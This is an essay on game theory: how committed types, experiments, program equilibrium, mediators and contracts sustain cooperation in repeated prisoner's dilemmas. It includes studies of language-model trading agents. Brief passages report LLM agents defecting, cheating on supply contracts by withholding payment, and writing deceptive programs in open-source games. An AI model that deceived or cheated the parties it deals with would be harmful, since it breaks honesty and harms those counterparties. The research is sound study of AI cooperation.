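If the others defect in round 9, for example, a player who defects in round 8 gets nine points whoever the partner is, seven from mutual cooperation and two from defecting. A player who waits gets 11 from a committed partner but only 7 from anyone else, an average of 8.6, so defecting first is better. As the others defect earlier, however, defecting before them means giving up more rounds of cooperation with committed partners. Once the others defect before round 8, a player who waits scores more. After day 7, the uncommitted participants in the experiment first defected in round 8.2 on average.

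The same arithmetic gives the 10 per cent threshold. If all the uncommitted players defect from the start, another who does the same gets 2 points from a committed partner and 0 from anyone else. A player who cooperates until round 10 gets 11 from a committed partner and −1 from anyone else. The two strategies have the same expected payoff when one player in ten is committed. Above that share, universal defection among the payoff maximisers cannot last, because some of them would gain by trying to cooperate.

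However, the experiment itself did not test the threshold. About 40 per cent of its players were committed, and Mao and colleagues describe the need for a critical mass as a hypothesis for future experiments. The simulated committed players also could not give up, whereas some real people did. The model also failed to reproduce a clear pattern in the data, in which cooperation in rounds 9 and 10 fell during each day and largely recovered by the start of the next.

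### Slow unravelling

Previous experiments had produced conflicting results on whether people defect earlier as they gain experience. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) attributes the conflict to two kinds of learning that happen at once. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperation and defection. With experience they settle on threshold plans, which removes stray defections from the early rounds and can make the average first defection later. Meanwhile, people who already use a threshold plan move their planned switch to defection to an earlier round. An experiment can therefore show more cooperation or less, depending on when it stops.

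Embrey and colleagues reanalysed five older experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one with 212 students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 games with changing partners. The games had either four or eight rounds, and either "easy" or "difficult" payoffs. To compare the four versions, the researchers calculated how many players must use grim trigger for it to earn as much as constant defection, if everyone plays one or the other.

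| Version | a | b | Break-even share of grim-trigger players | Cooperation in round 1, games 1–15 | Cooperation in round 1, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 4 | −2.83 | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 4 | −2.83 | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 2 | −1.42 | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 2 | −1.42 | 19% | 80% | 88% |

The two middle rows have the same break-even share by design. First-round cooperation rates in these two games did not differ significantly, although backward induction takes twice as many steps in one as in the other. This suggests that people cooperate in longer games because there is more to gain, not because the reasoning is too hard for them. It also fits the idea that the number of committed players needed for cooperation depends on the game. For the twenty-day experiment, the same measure gives a break-even share of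 11 per cent. This is slightly more than the 10 per cent calculated above, because a grim-trigger player does not cheat in round 10.

Cooperation had begun to unravel even in the easy eight-round game, the version with the most cooperation. Leaving aside round 1, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved one round earlier for every ten games. To see where this would lead, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation was still above 80 per cent at the end but slowly declining. In the three other versions it soon fell below 10 per cent.

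One simulation predicts that cooperation will stabilise and the other that it will keep declining, at least over 1,000 games. An important difference is that Mao and colleagues assumed a fixed group of committed players, while Embrey and colleagues treated nearly everyone as a learner whose beliefs could change. The first assumption seems closer to what people did over twenty days, since 36 of them kept cooperating at a cost to themselves. Students in the shorter experiment played at most 30 games, equal to a day and a half of the longer experiment, in which unravelling took about a week to stop. Embrey and colleagues say they cannot rule out that cooperation would eventually stabilise in the games where unravelling is slowest.

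The *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports a result that counts against the view that a committed minority sustains cooperation. It repeats the simulation of the easy eight-round game without the most cooperative students, and concludes that such people slow unravelling only to a limited extent. But 30 games are too few to show who would keep cooperating after hundreds of disappointments, so the simulation may not have removed the people who matter most.

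Cooperation that looks stable may also collapse later. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) simulated populations in which successful plans spread. Exploitation eventually wiped out cooperation, but only after long periods when the population seemed settled in a partly cooperative pattern. Two weeks without a significant change from one day to the next is good evidence that unravelling had nearly stopped, but it cannot show that cooperation would have lasted indefinitely.

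### Imitators and sincere reciprocators

If many committed players are needed, it matters whether people who cooperate are sincere reciprocators or imitators. The two behave alike for most of a game, so experimenters can tell them apart only where imitation has no benefit.

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 explanation directly in an experiment. Every subject made 200 choices. One group played twenty games of ten rounds, with a new partner for each game. Another group played 200 single rounds with changing partners, which left them no chance to build a reputation. Two more groups played ten-round games in which the partner might be a computer playing tit-for-tat. The probability of this was 50 per cent in one group and 0.1 per cent in the other.

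According to Embrey and colleagues' summary, the group with a 50 per cent chance of meeting the computer cooperated most. The group with a 0.1 per cent chance cooperated about as much as the group that met only people, and both cooperated significantly more than the group that played single rounds. By the end of the experiment, more than 60 per cent of subjects in each ten-round group cooperated in round 1, but fewer than 10 per cent did in round 10.

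These results show that people cooperate more when they are more likely to face a committed type, as the 1982 model requires, but not that a 0.1 per cent chance is enough. Subjects given that chance cooperated no more than subjects who faced no computers, so their cooperation probably depended on what they already believed about other people. The effect of the 50 per cent chance doesn't prove that subjects were imitating the committed type, because a sincere reciprocator would also cooperate more with a computer that never defects first, having less to retaliate against.

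The single rounds are more informative because an imitator has no reason to cooperate in them. Andreoni and Miller found that some subjects still cooperated after 200 rounds, and concluded that the population contains a significant number of altruists. They call the reputations in the ten-round games "well-deserved" because people who expected cooperative partners were right. But cooperation in a single round isn't reciprocity, since the partner hasn't yet done anything to reciprocate. It shows that some people don't simply maximise their own payoff, but it doesn't show that they would punish a cheat.

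The last round of a longer game is a better test of reciprocity. An imitator gains nothing by cooperating in round 10 and should defect, while a sincere reciprocator will cooperate if the partner has done so until then. The 36 resilient cooperators passed this test in most of their games for weeks, which is the best evidence here that many people are sincere conditional cooperators.

Even so, some of them may have been imitators thinking further ahead. Several people told Mao and colleagues that cooperation was in their own interest because the experiment was so long. Each daily session had about fifty players, so two people would have met seven or eight times on average without recognising each other. A player who defected in round 10 might have made future partners more suspicious. Others cited fairness or the other player's welfare, and some gave only their rule of cooperating until the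 partner defected.

Other experiments suggest that imitation is the more common motive. Embrey and colleagues cite two studies that separate strategic from sincere cooperation, by Reuben and Suetens and by Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, and both found mainly strategic motives. However, cooperation increased in an experiment that revealed players' past behaviour to their partners, contrary to what the usual reputation account predicts.

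Inferring motives from play is risky because people often fail to follow any simple theory. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play repeated dilemmas against a computer that they knew was following grim trigger. Subjects had no human partner to be kind to, and they knew how the computer would respond, yet only 1 to 3 per cent always played as a rational player would. Someone who cooperates when defecting would earn more may be a sincere reciprocator or may have miscalculated.

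### The reply from defenders of a small prior

Someone who thinks a small prior is enough can point out that much of the cooperation in these experiments came from imitators. The 58 uncommitted people in the twenty-day experiment were a majority, and they typically cooperated for about seven rounds out of ten because they might be facing someone who would cooperate to the end, as the 1982 model predicts. On this reading, the experiments confirm the model's mechanism and differ from it only in how large the chance of meeting a committed cooperator has to be.

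The required share also falls quickly as games get longer. When all the other uncommitted players always defect, a payoff maximiser does better by cooperating until the last round if the committed share exceeds

−b/(H − 1 − b),

where H is the number of rounds. With two rounds, this is the threshold −b/(1 − b) from the supply contract. With b = −1, it is simply 1/H, which gives 10 per cent for ten rounds, 1 per cent for a hundred and 0.1 per cent for a thousand. For the ten-week supply contract, where b = −0.5, it is about 5 per cent. A "sizeable" minority may therefore be necessary only because experimenters use short games. The formula shows when it pays to start cooperating in a population of defectors, not how long the cooperation will then last within each game.

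This reply narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it. However long the game, the threshold for players who really are committed is above zero. A belief that such players exist can substitute for them only until experience corrects it, so the remaining question is how fast players learn. A restaurant chain that signed ten-week contracts one after another would need 77 years to complete four hundred of them, and it could keep a mistaken belief about its suppliers for a long time. A wholesaler running four hundred such contracts at once would see how all of them ended within ten weeks.

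## The case for changing the rules instead

A wholesaler with four hundred contracts would soon learn how many of its suppliers' agents were committed, but it could do little to change that number, because other companies build and configure those agents. The third position is therefore to leave the agents' aims alone and change the rules of the interaction, so that an agent interested only in its own payoff still does best by cooperating.

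In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Emanuel Tewolde, who led the CoopEval experiments, describes a platform where agents from many providers trade and the designer has little influence over their goals. Training or instructing a model to cooperate helps only if its provider or user chooses to do so, and the pursuit of profit discourages them. In Sajja and Zimmermann's catering contracts, agents earned less when they had instructions or incentives not to cheat, so a deployer that chose its agents by profit would replace the honest ones.

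Training may have a similar effect. *CoopEval* cites two studies in which models trained to reason better cooperated less. It also points out that learning algorithms tend to end up defecting in single-round dilemmas.

### Programs that read each other

One change of rules makes cooperation possible in a single round, without payments or an outside authority. Each deployer submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses a move. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named the solution *program equilibrium* in 2004, although other researchers had described the idea since the 1980s. It is a Nash equilibrium between the deployers, who choose programs instead of moves.

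Take a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used so far, the argument runs as follows:

1. If both deployers submit this program, the codes match, both programs cooperate and each side gets 1.
2. If the customer's deployer submits anything else, the codes differ and the supplier's program defects.
3. Against a defector, the customer can get at most 0, so the switch costs its deployer at least one point. The same is true for the supplier.

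A lone defector would still get 1.5, but any program that defects against this one must have different code. The program is a committed type. The other side can read the commitment instead of guessing how likely it is, so cooperation doesn't require a long game or a favourable prior.

But mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and so do many unequal arrangements. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan, the computer scientist gives the example of one player cooperating 60 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates. With the payoffs used here, the first would get 1.2 and the second 0.4. Both do better than the 0 they would get from mutual defection, so a threat to defect can sustain the arrangement.

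The matching program is also fragile. Oesterheld points out that one extra space in the code is enough to make both sides defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, doubt its practical value because agents built for different purposes will have different code.

Researchers have therefore designed programs that respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. One design searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. Nobody can exploit it, because it cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate in return. The outcome is less obvious when two of these programs meet, since each seems to need the other's decision first.

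The solution comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under the theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If the statement had a proof, both searches would find it and both programs would cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this from the code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the statement itself, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

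*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that the result holds for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the theory of such programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

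*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) replaces proof with simulation. With a small probability, say 1 per cent, Oesterheld's program cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other to an average depth of about a hundred levels, until one cooperates without looking and each level above copies that cooperation. A program that always defects would earn an average of 0.015 against Oesterheld's program, instead of the 1 it could earn by cooperating. Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat. The design doesn't generally work with three or more players, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) addresses this with a more general version. According to Oesterheld, a simulating program and a proof-searching program will cooperate with each other,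 so two deployers don't need to agree on a method.

These results are still far from applying to trading agents built on language models. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe such transparency as out of reach for current systems, and Oesterheld doubts that people can prove much about the programs they use in practice. Partial access helps less: when Duclaux and colleagues gave programs only limited information about their opponents in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell as the information became poorer. Agents that can write suitable programs won't necessarily cooperate either. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, language models wrote programs for such games that included both deceptive and cooperative strategies. Each side would also need attestation that the code it reads is the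 code the other side is running.

### Mediators and contracts

A *mediator* is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Suppose the mediator in the supply contract cooperates for both agents if both delegate and, if only one delegates, defects on that agent's behalf. The table shows the supplier's payoff.

| | Customer cooperates | Customer defects | Customer delegates |
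|---|---|---|---|
| **Supplier cooperates** | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Supplier defects** | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Supplier delegates** | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is one point better if the customer also delegates. A supplier that cares only about its own payoff can therefore delegate without having to guess what kind of customer it faces.

A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose both agents agree that whoever defects in a round pays the other 0.75. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The table lists the supplier's payoff first.

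| | Customer cooperates | Customer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| **Supplier defects** | 0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

Each agent now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 0.5 would have this effect, because defecting gains half a point in the original game. Both agents should also want to sign the contract, since it raises their payoffs from 0 to 1. But if each expects the other to reject the contract and defect, neither gains by accepting it alone.

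### CoopEval's comparison

CoopEval tested how well language models use such rules. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning switched on and one without. Each had instructions to maximise its own points. The researchers tried every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions in four dilemmas:

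- In the *prisoner's dilemma*, mutual cooperation paid 2 each and mutual defection 1. A lone defector got 3 and a lone cooperator 0.
- In the *traveller's dilemma*, two sellers each chose a price from $2 to $5. Equal prices paid both sellers that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller got the lower price plus $2 and the other got the lower price minus $2, so each had reason to undercut.
- In the *trust game*, an investor decided whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decided whether to share the returns.
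- In the *public goods game*, three players could pay into a pool, which grew by half before they split it equally.

The models played each dilemma as a single round and then under four mechanisms. Under *repetition*, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under *reputation*, players changed partners every round but saw the new partner's record. A longer version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. Under *mediation* and *contracts*, the models proposed mediators or contracts themselves and voted on them.

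In single rounds, the five newer models almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games, but contributed only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. The instruction to maximise points probably explains some of the defection, but a company's trading agent is likely to have a similar instruction.

The next table scales payoffs so that 0 is what the players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate.

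| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.227 | – |
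| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts did best on average, largely because of their results in the public goods game, where each player has to deal with two others. In the trust game, simple repetition did better than mediation or contracts. Theory does not predict these differences, since CoopEval proves that each mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium. For repetition and the longer form of reputation, the proof requires that further rounds be likely enough. Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier for a model to understand because they reduce the problem to a choice with visible payoffs.

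Repetition lost much of its effect when partners changed. The average fell from 0.587 to 0.321, and giving the models more information about past partners reduced it further. In the reputation setting, the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. These results suggest that a good record may not sustain cooperation in an open market, where an agent may meet each partner only once. Tewolde cautions that the models had no way to agree on what a good record was, so a better-designed reputation system might do much better.

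CoopEval simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the more cooperative GPT-4o died out and payoffs fell almost to the level of universal defection. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the less capable cooperators became less common instead, and payoffs rose almost to the maximum. Selection favoured cooperation once the rules rewarded it. But the simulation only changed the proportions of six existing models. It did not train any of them to find loopholes in a contract, as a deployer looking for profit might.

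### Where contracts run out

Defenders of committed types can reply that CoopEval gave contracts ideal conditions. Software collected every payment, and the players chose from at most four clearly defined actions. But in the restaurant chain's contract, the sums are too small to justify going to court, and "worse goods than promised" may be hard to define.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* shows how much the form of a contract matters. In its board game, two copies of the same model cross a grid of coloured squares, and each may need the other to pay for some of its moves. On boards where neither could finish alone, both finished in 61 per cent of games when they had no contract. The rate rose to 79 per cent when software turned their agreement into code and carried it out automatically. It was only 46 per cent, worse than with no contract, when the agreement stayed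 in ordinary language and another model interpreted it at every move. Both kinds of contract covered too few squares on average, but players with an ordinary-language contract made fewer of the extra deals they needed, often because they treated the contract as sufficient.

Models are also poor at anticipating what a contract should cover. In Sajja and Zimmermann's main experiment, none of the agents' 159 agreements included a clause for unexpected events, although ingredients could spoil and deliveries could go missing. Prompting the agents to add such clauses did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to fulfil. Some problems are easy to fix. Customers typically cheated by withholding the final payment once all the goods had arrived, and a rule could prevent this by requiring them to pay into a third party's account beforehand. It is harder to write a rule for spoilage that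 only the supplier can see.

A committed supplier could help in these cases. It would deliver honestly even if no clause required it, and a customer playing tit-for-tat needs only to notice cheating, not prove it to an outsider. This advantage is clearest where nobody can enforce a contract. When bad luck is hard to tell from cheating, conditional cooperators also have trouble, because a tit-for-tat customer that mistakes spoilage for fraud will retaliate against an honest supplier.

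Changing the rules doesn't remove the need for commitment. A mediator works only if it keeps to its published plan, and a contract works only if the enforcement software does what the parties expect, so both serve the same function as a committed player. A mediator is practical because many traders can inspect and rely on it instead of judging every agent they meet. The risk is that they all depend on whoever controls it.

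None of these experiments compares the two approaches directly. CoopEval did not include agents built to be committed. Sajja and Zimmermann paired models with a program that honours a contract until the other side breaks it, but nothing enforced the contract. The board game had enforcement but no committed players, and each pair met only once.

A decisive experiment would use the same long contract throughout and vary both the share of committed agents and whether software enforces the terms. The contract would have to omit some important events, and deployers would have to be free to retrain or replace agents that earned too little. The case for committed types would be strong if deployers kept these agents and others kept cooperating with them in situations the contract did not cover. If deployers soon replaced the committed agents while enforced contracts continued to work, changing the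 rules would be the better choice, at least for dealings that a contract can describe.

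## Which committed types lead to cooperation

When a contract leaves something out, the customer can rely only on its beliefs about the supplier. The 1982 proof covers a customer that suspects the supplier of playing tit-for-tat. The customer might instead suspect that the supplier is always honest, enjoys a fair exchange, or follows some plan that favours the supplier. Equally strong suspicions can have very different effects, depending on the kind of supplier they concern.

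### Suppliers that are always honest

Suppose the customer thinks the supplier may be an unconditional cooperator, which delivers good produce every week even if the customer never pays in full. The table shows the customer's total over ten weeks under two plans, against four kinds of supplier.

| Supplier's plan | Customer defects every week | Customer cooperates until week ten or until the supplier defects | Gain from cooperating |
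|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 15 | 10.5 | −4.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.5 | 10.5 | 9 |
| Grim trigger | 1.5 | 10.5 | 9 |
| Always defect | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The customer does best against an unconditional cooperator by cheating every week, since nothing it does affects the next delivery. A payoff-maximising supplier therefore has no reason to imitate an unconditional cooperator. It would lose half a point on each honest delivery, and the customer would cheat it anyway. Both payoff maximisers defect from the start, as they would without unconditional cooperators. This holds whatever the probability of an unconditional cooperator. A customer that is 90 per cent sure of facing one expects 13.5 points from ten weeks of cheating.

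Tit-for-tat and grim trigger give the customer a reason to cooperate because the supplier's later deliveries depend on what the customer does now. The supplier also has to respond promptly. If it retaliates only after two defections in a row, a customer can cheat it every other week and again in the last week, for a total of 13 times.

Unconditional cooperators do not help even when some suppliers play tit-for-tat. If the customer cooperates in week nine and defects in week ten, instead of defecting in both weeks, it gains one point against tit-for-tat. It loses half a point against a supplier that is about to cheat, and also half a point against an unconditional cooperator, which it could have cheated twice. So the customer still cooperates in week nine only if the probability of tit-for-tat exceeds one third, whether the other suppliers are unconditional cooperators or about to cheat.

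In games other than the prisoner's dilemma, a player can benefit from imitating a type that always makes the same move. In the chain-store game, the tough type fights every competitor that enters. The best reply to such a firm is to stay out, so a firm that imitates the tough type can keep competitors away. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a player that always cooperates is to defect, which is not the response an imitator wants.

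Making agents care about each other can produce unconditional cooperators, which other agents can exploit. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2021) models an altruist as a player that adds a fraction of the other player's payoff to its own. With the payoffs used here, a supplier that weights the customer's payoff at more than one third of its own prefers to cooperate in a single round, whatever it expects the customer to do. A payoff-maximising customer that knows this will cheat it.

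Altruism has a different effect when players lose more by being cheated. Hashidate gives an example with a = 2 and b = −2, where each player's altruism is between one third and one. All these players cooperate if they expect cooperation, and almost all defect if they expect defection. The same payoffs and correct beliefs about altruism therefore allow two equilibria, one in which everyone cooperates and one in which everyone defects.

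### Players who enjoy reciprocated cooperation

A tit-for-tat supplier delivers honestly in week ten after an honest week nine, even though the customer is certain to cheat it. No fixed set of weekly payoffs gives a supplier a reason to do this. Kreps and colleagues therefore asked whether cooperation could also arise if the players were uncertain only about each other's weekly payoffs. In their second model, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys cooperation when it is reciprocated.

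Such a player has a value of a below 1. If a is 0.8, for example, the player gets 1 point for cooperating with a cooperator and only 0.8 for cheating it, so it prefers to cooperate. But it would still rather defect than cooperate alone. We call this player a willing partner. It is not committed to any plan, because it cooperates only when it expects the other player to do so too.

For example, cooperation can work in a two-week contract where each agent believes that the other is a willing partner with probability 0.75 and otherwise has the usual payoffs. Both agents cooperate in week one, whatever their type. In week two, willing partners cooperate if both agents cooperated in week one, and agents with the usual payoffs defect.

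- A willing partner expects 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 from cooperating in week two, and 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 from defecting.
- An ordinary agent that cooperates in week one and then defects expects 1 + 0.75 × 1.5 = 2.125. If it defects in week one, it gets 1.5 and gives itself away, and the other agent defects in week two.

Ordinary agents therefore behave well in week one to pass as willing partners. According to Kreps and colleagues, a small probability that the other side is a willing partner is enough in a long game. They describe an equilibrium in which both sides cooperate until the last few rounds, and each treats a single defection as proof that the other has ordinary payoffs. They leave out the details because the play near the end is complicated.

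Willing partners support cooperation only if each side thinks the other might be one. Suppose everyone knows that the customer has ordinary payoffs, and only the supplier might be a willing partner. The customer will defect in week ten, the last week. A willing supplier foresees this and defects too, since it does not want to be cheated. Both therefore defect in week ten whatever has happened before, and by backward induction they defect in every earlier week too. A tit-for-tat supplier prevents this because it would cooperate in week ten if the customer had cooperated in week nine, even at a loss to itself.

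A more serious weakness, which Kreps and colleagues acknowledge, is that defection throughout remains an equilibrium of the second model, however long the game. If both sides expect defection, a willing partner also does best to defect, even if each agent is certain that the other is a willing partner. Cooperation therefore depends on the agents expecting it, as in Hashidate's example. With tit-for-tat, by contrast, every sequential equilibrium of a long game is mostly cooperative, because the committed type starts by cooperating no matter what it expects.

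Sensible agents might pick the equilibrium that is better for both, but the 1982 result was striking because cooperation didn't depend on which equilibrium the agents picked, and an argument that relies on their choice loses that advantage.

### When both sides know the type is absent

A numerical example makes it easier to believe that two agents can cooperate when both know the supplier is not committed. Kreps and colleagues describe this case with three possible states of the world. For example, the customer's company may have obtained a copy of the supplier agent's instructions, and the supplier does not know whether it has.

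| State | Supplier | Customer has seen the instructions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Committed to tit-for-tat | No | 4/19 |
| 2 | Payoff maximiser | No | 6/19 |
| 3 | Payoff maximiser | Yes | 9/19 |

The supplier knows its own type, so it can tell state 1 from the others, but it cannot tell state 2 from state 3. A customer that has not seen the instructions cannot tell state 1 from state 2. Suppose state 3 is the true state and the contract runs for ten weeks. The agents can then reason as follows.

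1. A customer without the instructions gives tit-for-tat a probability of 4/10. This is the familiar case of q = 0.4, so it cooperates through week nine, and a payoff-maximising supplier that faced it would cheat in week nine.
2. A customer with the instructions foresees this, and gets in first by defecting in week eight.
3. The supplier thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the customer has not seen the instructions. If it plans to stay honest through week eight, it earns 9.5 against a customer without the instructions and 6.5 against a customer with them, for an average of 7.7. Cheating in week eight would bring an average of 7.6. Cheating in week seven would bring 7.5. It therefore stays honest.

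In state 3, both agents cooperate for seven weeks. The customer scores 8.5 points and the supplier 6.5, although both knew from the start that the supplier was a payoff maximiser. The customer cooperates because defecting early would reveal to the supplier that the customer had seen the instructions.

The same calculation applies to longer chains of doubt. If there is a fourth state, and the state that sustains the pretence again has a probability of 0.4, cooperation lasts six weeks. Each further state shortens cooperation by a week, so with ten states there is none.

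These doubts are fairly large because the agents have little to gain from maintaining a reputation over only ten weeks. Kreps and colleagues allow the true state a probability close to one, but their result then requires a long game. This kind of cooperation is also fragile. If the customer's company sent the supplier's company a single message admitting that it had the instructions, the facts would become common knowledge and the cooperation would end at once.

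### Payoff maximisers that act as if committed

A supplier that maximises the sum of its weekly payoffs can still act like a tit-for-tat player if its beliefs about those payoffs are unusual enough. Weinstein and Yildiz construct such a supplier, called the "twin", which does not know whether honest or bad deliveries are better for it. The twin also believes that its own move accounts for only a small part of its weekly payoff, less than one nineteenth in a ten-week contract, and that the rest depends on whether the customer rewards it.

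The agent cares mostly about the reward until week nine. It considers a range of peculiar customers and expects a sure reward in week ten if it has followed tit-for-tat until then. Otherwise, the reward is less likely or will not come.

In week ten no further reward can follow, so only the effect of the twin's own move matters. By then the twin has learned from the customer's behaviour which move is better for it, and given its beliefs, this is always the move tit-for-tat prescribes. For example, if the customer paid honestly in week nine, the twin concludes that an honest delivery is in its interest in week ten.

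The peculiar customers can be extremely rare. Suppose an ordinary customer assigns the twin a probability of 10 per cent. The peculiar customers and the other extra types then need only about 0.1 per cent of the total probability between them. The twin is at least 98.9 per cent sure that it faces an ordinary customer, but it believes that all its moves would give it the same payoff against an ordinary customer, so it plans for the peculiar ones.

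Weinstein and Yildiz prove that, in sequential equilibrium, an ordinary customer treats the twin just like a committed supplier. The proof assumes, as models with committed types usually do, that a supplier that departs from the committed plan convinces the customer that it is an ordinary payoff maximiser. They add that an experimenter who saw only the players' moves could hardly tell the two explanations apart. For the same reason, a record of an AI agent's trades would not show whether a fixed rule or odd beliefs had produced them.

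The twin cannot exist if all the possible payoffs are close to those of the dilemma, as the running example shows. Defection there is better than cooperation by half a point whatever the other player does. If it is common knowledge that every payoff is less than a quarter of a point from its stated value, defection is still better in every case. Everyone then defects in the last week whatever they believe, and by backward induction, they defect in every earlier week too.

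A 1 per cent chance that an agent is committed to tit-for-tat is enough to sustain cooperation if the contract is long enough. Uncertainty about the payoffs never sustains cooperation when agents know each payoff to within a quarter of a point, even if they know nothing more about it.

Many economic models assume that every player knows its own payoffs, but the twin does not. Weinstein and Yildiz do not know how much of their result holds under that assumption. They can still build twins for some plans, but perhaps not for all. They also can no longer use their method of making the twin indifferent towards ordinary customers, because that method requires the twin's payoffs to depend on the kind of customer it meets.

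An AI agent might plausibly not know its own payoffs. The supplier's agent, for example, may not know how much its company saves by sending worse produce. But the twin must also believe that customers know this better than it does and that their behaviour reveals it, and nobody has much reason to suspect that a trading agent holds these beliefs.

### A different type for every outcome

The main objection to this approach is that tit-for-tat is only one of many types a customer might suspect. Fudenberg and Maskin show that other types can lead to almost any result.

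Their theorem concerns two players and a long but finite game. It applies to any pair of average payoffs that the players could produce by some pattern of moves, as long as each player gets more than it can guarantee itself. In the supply contract, each side can guarantee itself 0 by always defecting. For any such pair and any positive probability, however small, there is a committed type such that, if each player is that type with that probability, a long enough game has a sequential equilibrium whose average payoffs are as close as desired to the chosen pair.

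Suppose the supplier wants to cheat every second week and have the customer tolerate it. The customer would always pay in full, and the supplier would deliver honestly only in odd weeks. The supplier would then average 1.25 per week and the customer 0.25. The type that supports this outcome follows the pattern as long as the other side does, and defects permanently after any departure from it. Assume each agent is of this type with probability 0.1.

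An ordinary customer with 100 weeks left gets at most 1.5 points if it refuses to go along, because both sides will defect from then on and it will earn nothing more. If it goes along, it earns 25 points from a committed supplier. An uncommitted supplier might abandon the pattern at a bad moment, but the customer then loses at most one point. The expected payoff from going along is therefore at least 0.1 × 25 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.6 points, which is more than 1.5, so the customer accepts. The supplier has even more reason to keep to the pattern. In a contract of 1,000 weeks, the two agents follow it for at least 901 weeks.

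With the same prior of 0.1 on tit-for-tat, the customer would average close to 1 point per week in a very long contract, compared with about a quarter of a point here. The two cases differ only in the kind of commitment that the agents suspect.

This simple argument covers every outcome that both players prefer to an equilibrium of the single round, which is enough for the dilemma. In some other games, a player can hold its opponent's payoff below the equilibrium level, though doing so often lowers its own payoff too. Fudenberg and Maskin extend the theorem to such games with a more elaborate type, which punishes the opponent near the end of the game for departures during a transitional phase. The extension requires players to take a departure in that phase as a sign that the other player is committed, and it fails if they take it as a sign that the other player is not.

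David Kreps, who co-wrote the 1982 paper, objected that the belief that a player who abandons the committed plan is committed is hard to justify, since an ordinary player seems more likely to abandon it. Fudenberg and Maskin responded by changing the committed type so that it occasionally makes each possible move in that phase. Ordinary players never depart from the plan then, so any departure shows that a player is committed.

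### How much the objection proves

Fudenberg and Maskin suggest judging each equilibrium by the type it needs, rather than concluding that models with committed types are useless. Tit-for-tat does well by this standard because it is short, treats both sides alike, and won Axelrod's tournaments. A type that is honest only in odd weeks does worse, because nobody has an obvious reason to suspect a stranger of being that type.

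Human behaviour supports this reply to some extent. In the twenty-day experiment by Mao and colleagues, almost everyone settled on a threshold plan or grim trigger, neither of which resembles the odd-week pattern.

Kreps and colleagues fix the type and show that every sequential equilibrium of a long game is mostly cooperative, whereas Fudenberg and Maskin choose a type to suit the outcome and show that one equilibrium produces that outcome. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem does not cover a customer who suspects several types at once. Adding a type to the customer's list is sometimes harmless. For example, Weinstein and Yildiz note that if tit-for-tat is on the list, adding a type that always defects still leaves cooperation in all but a few rounds. They also point out that predictions depend much less on the list when the uninformed player cares only about the current round, but the customer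 here also cares about later rounds.

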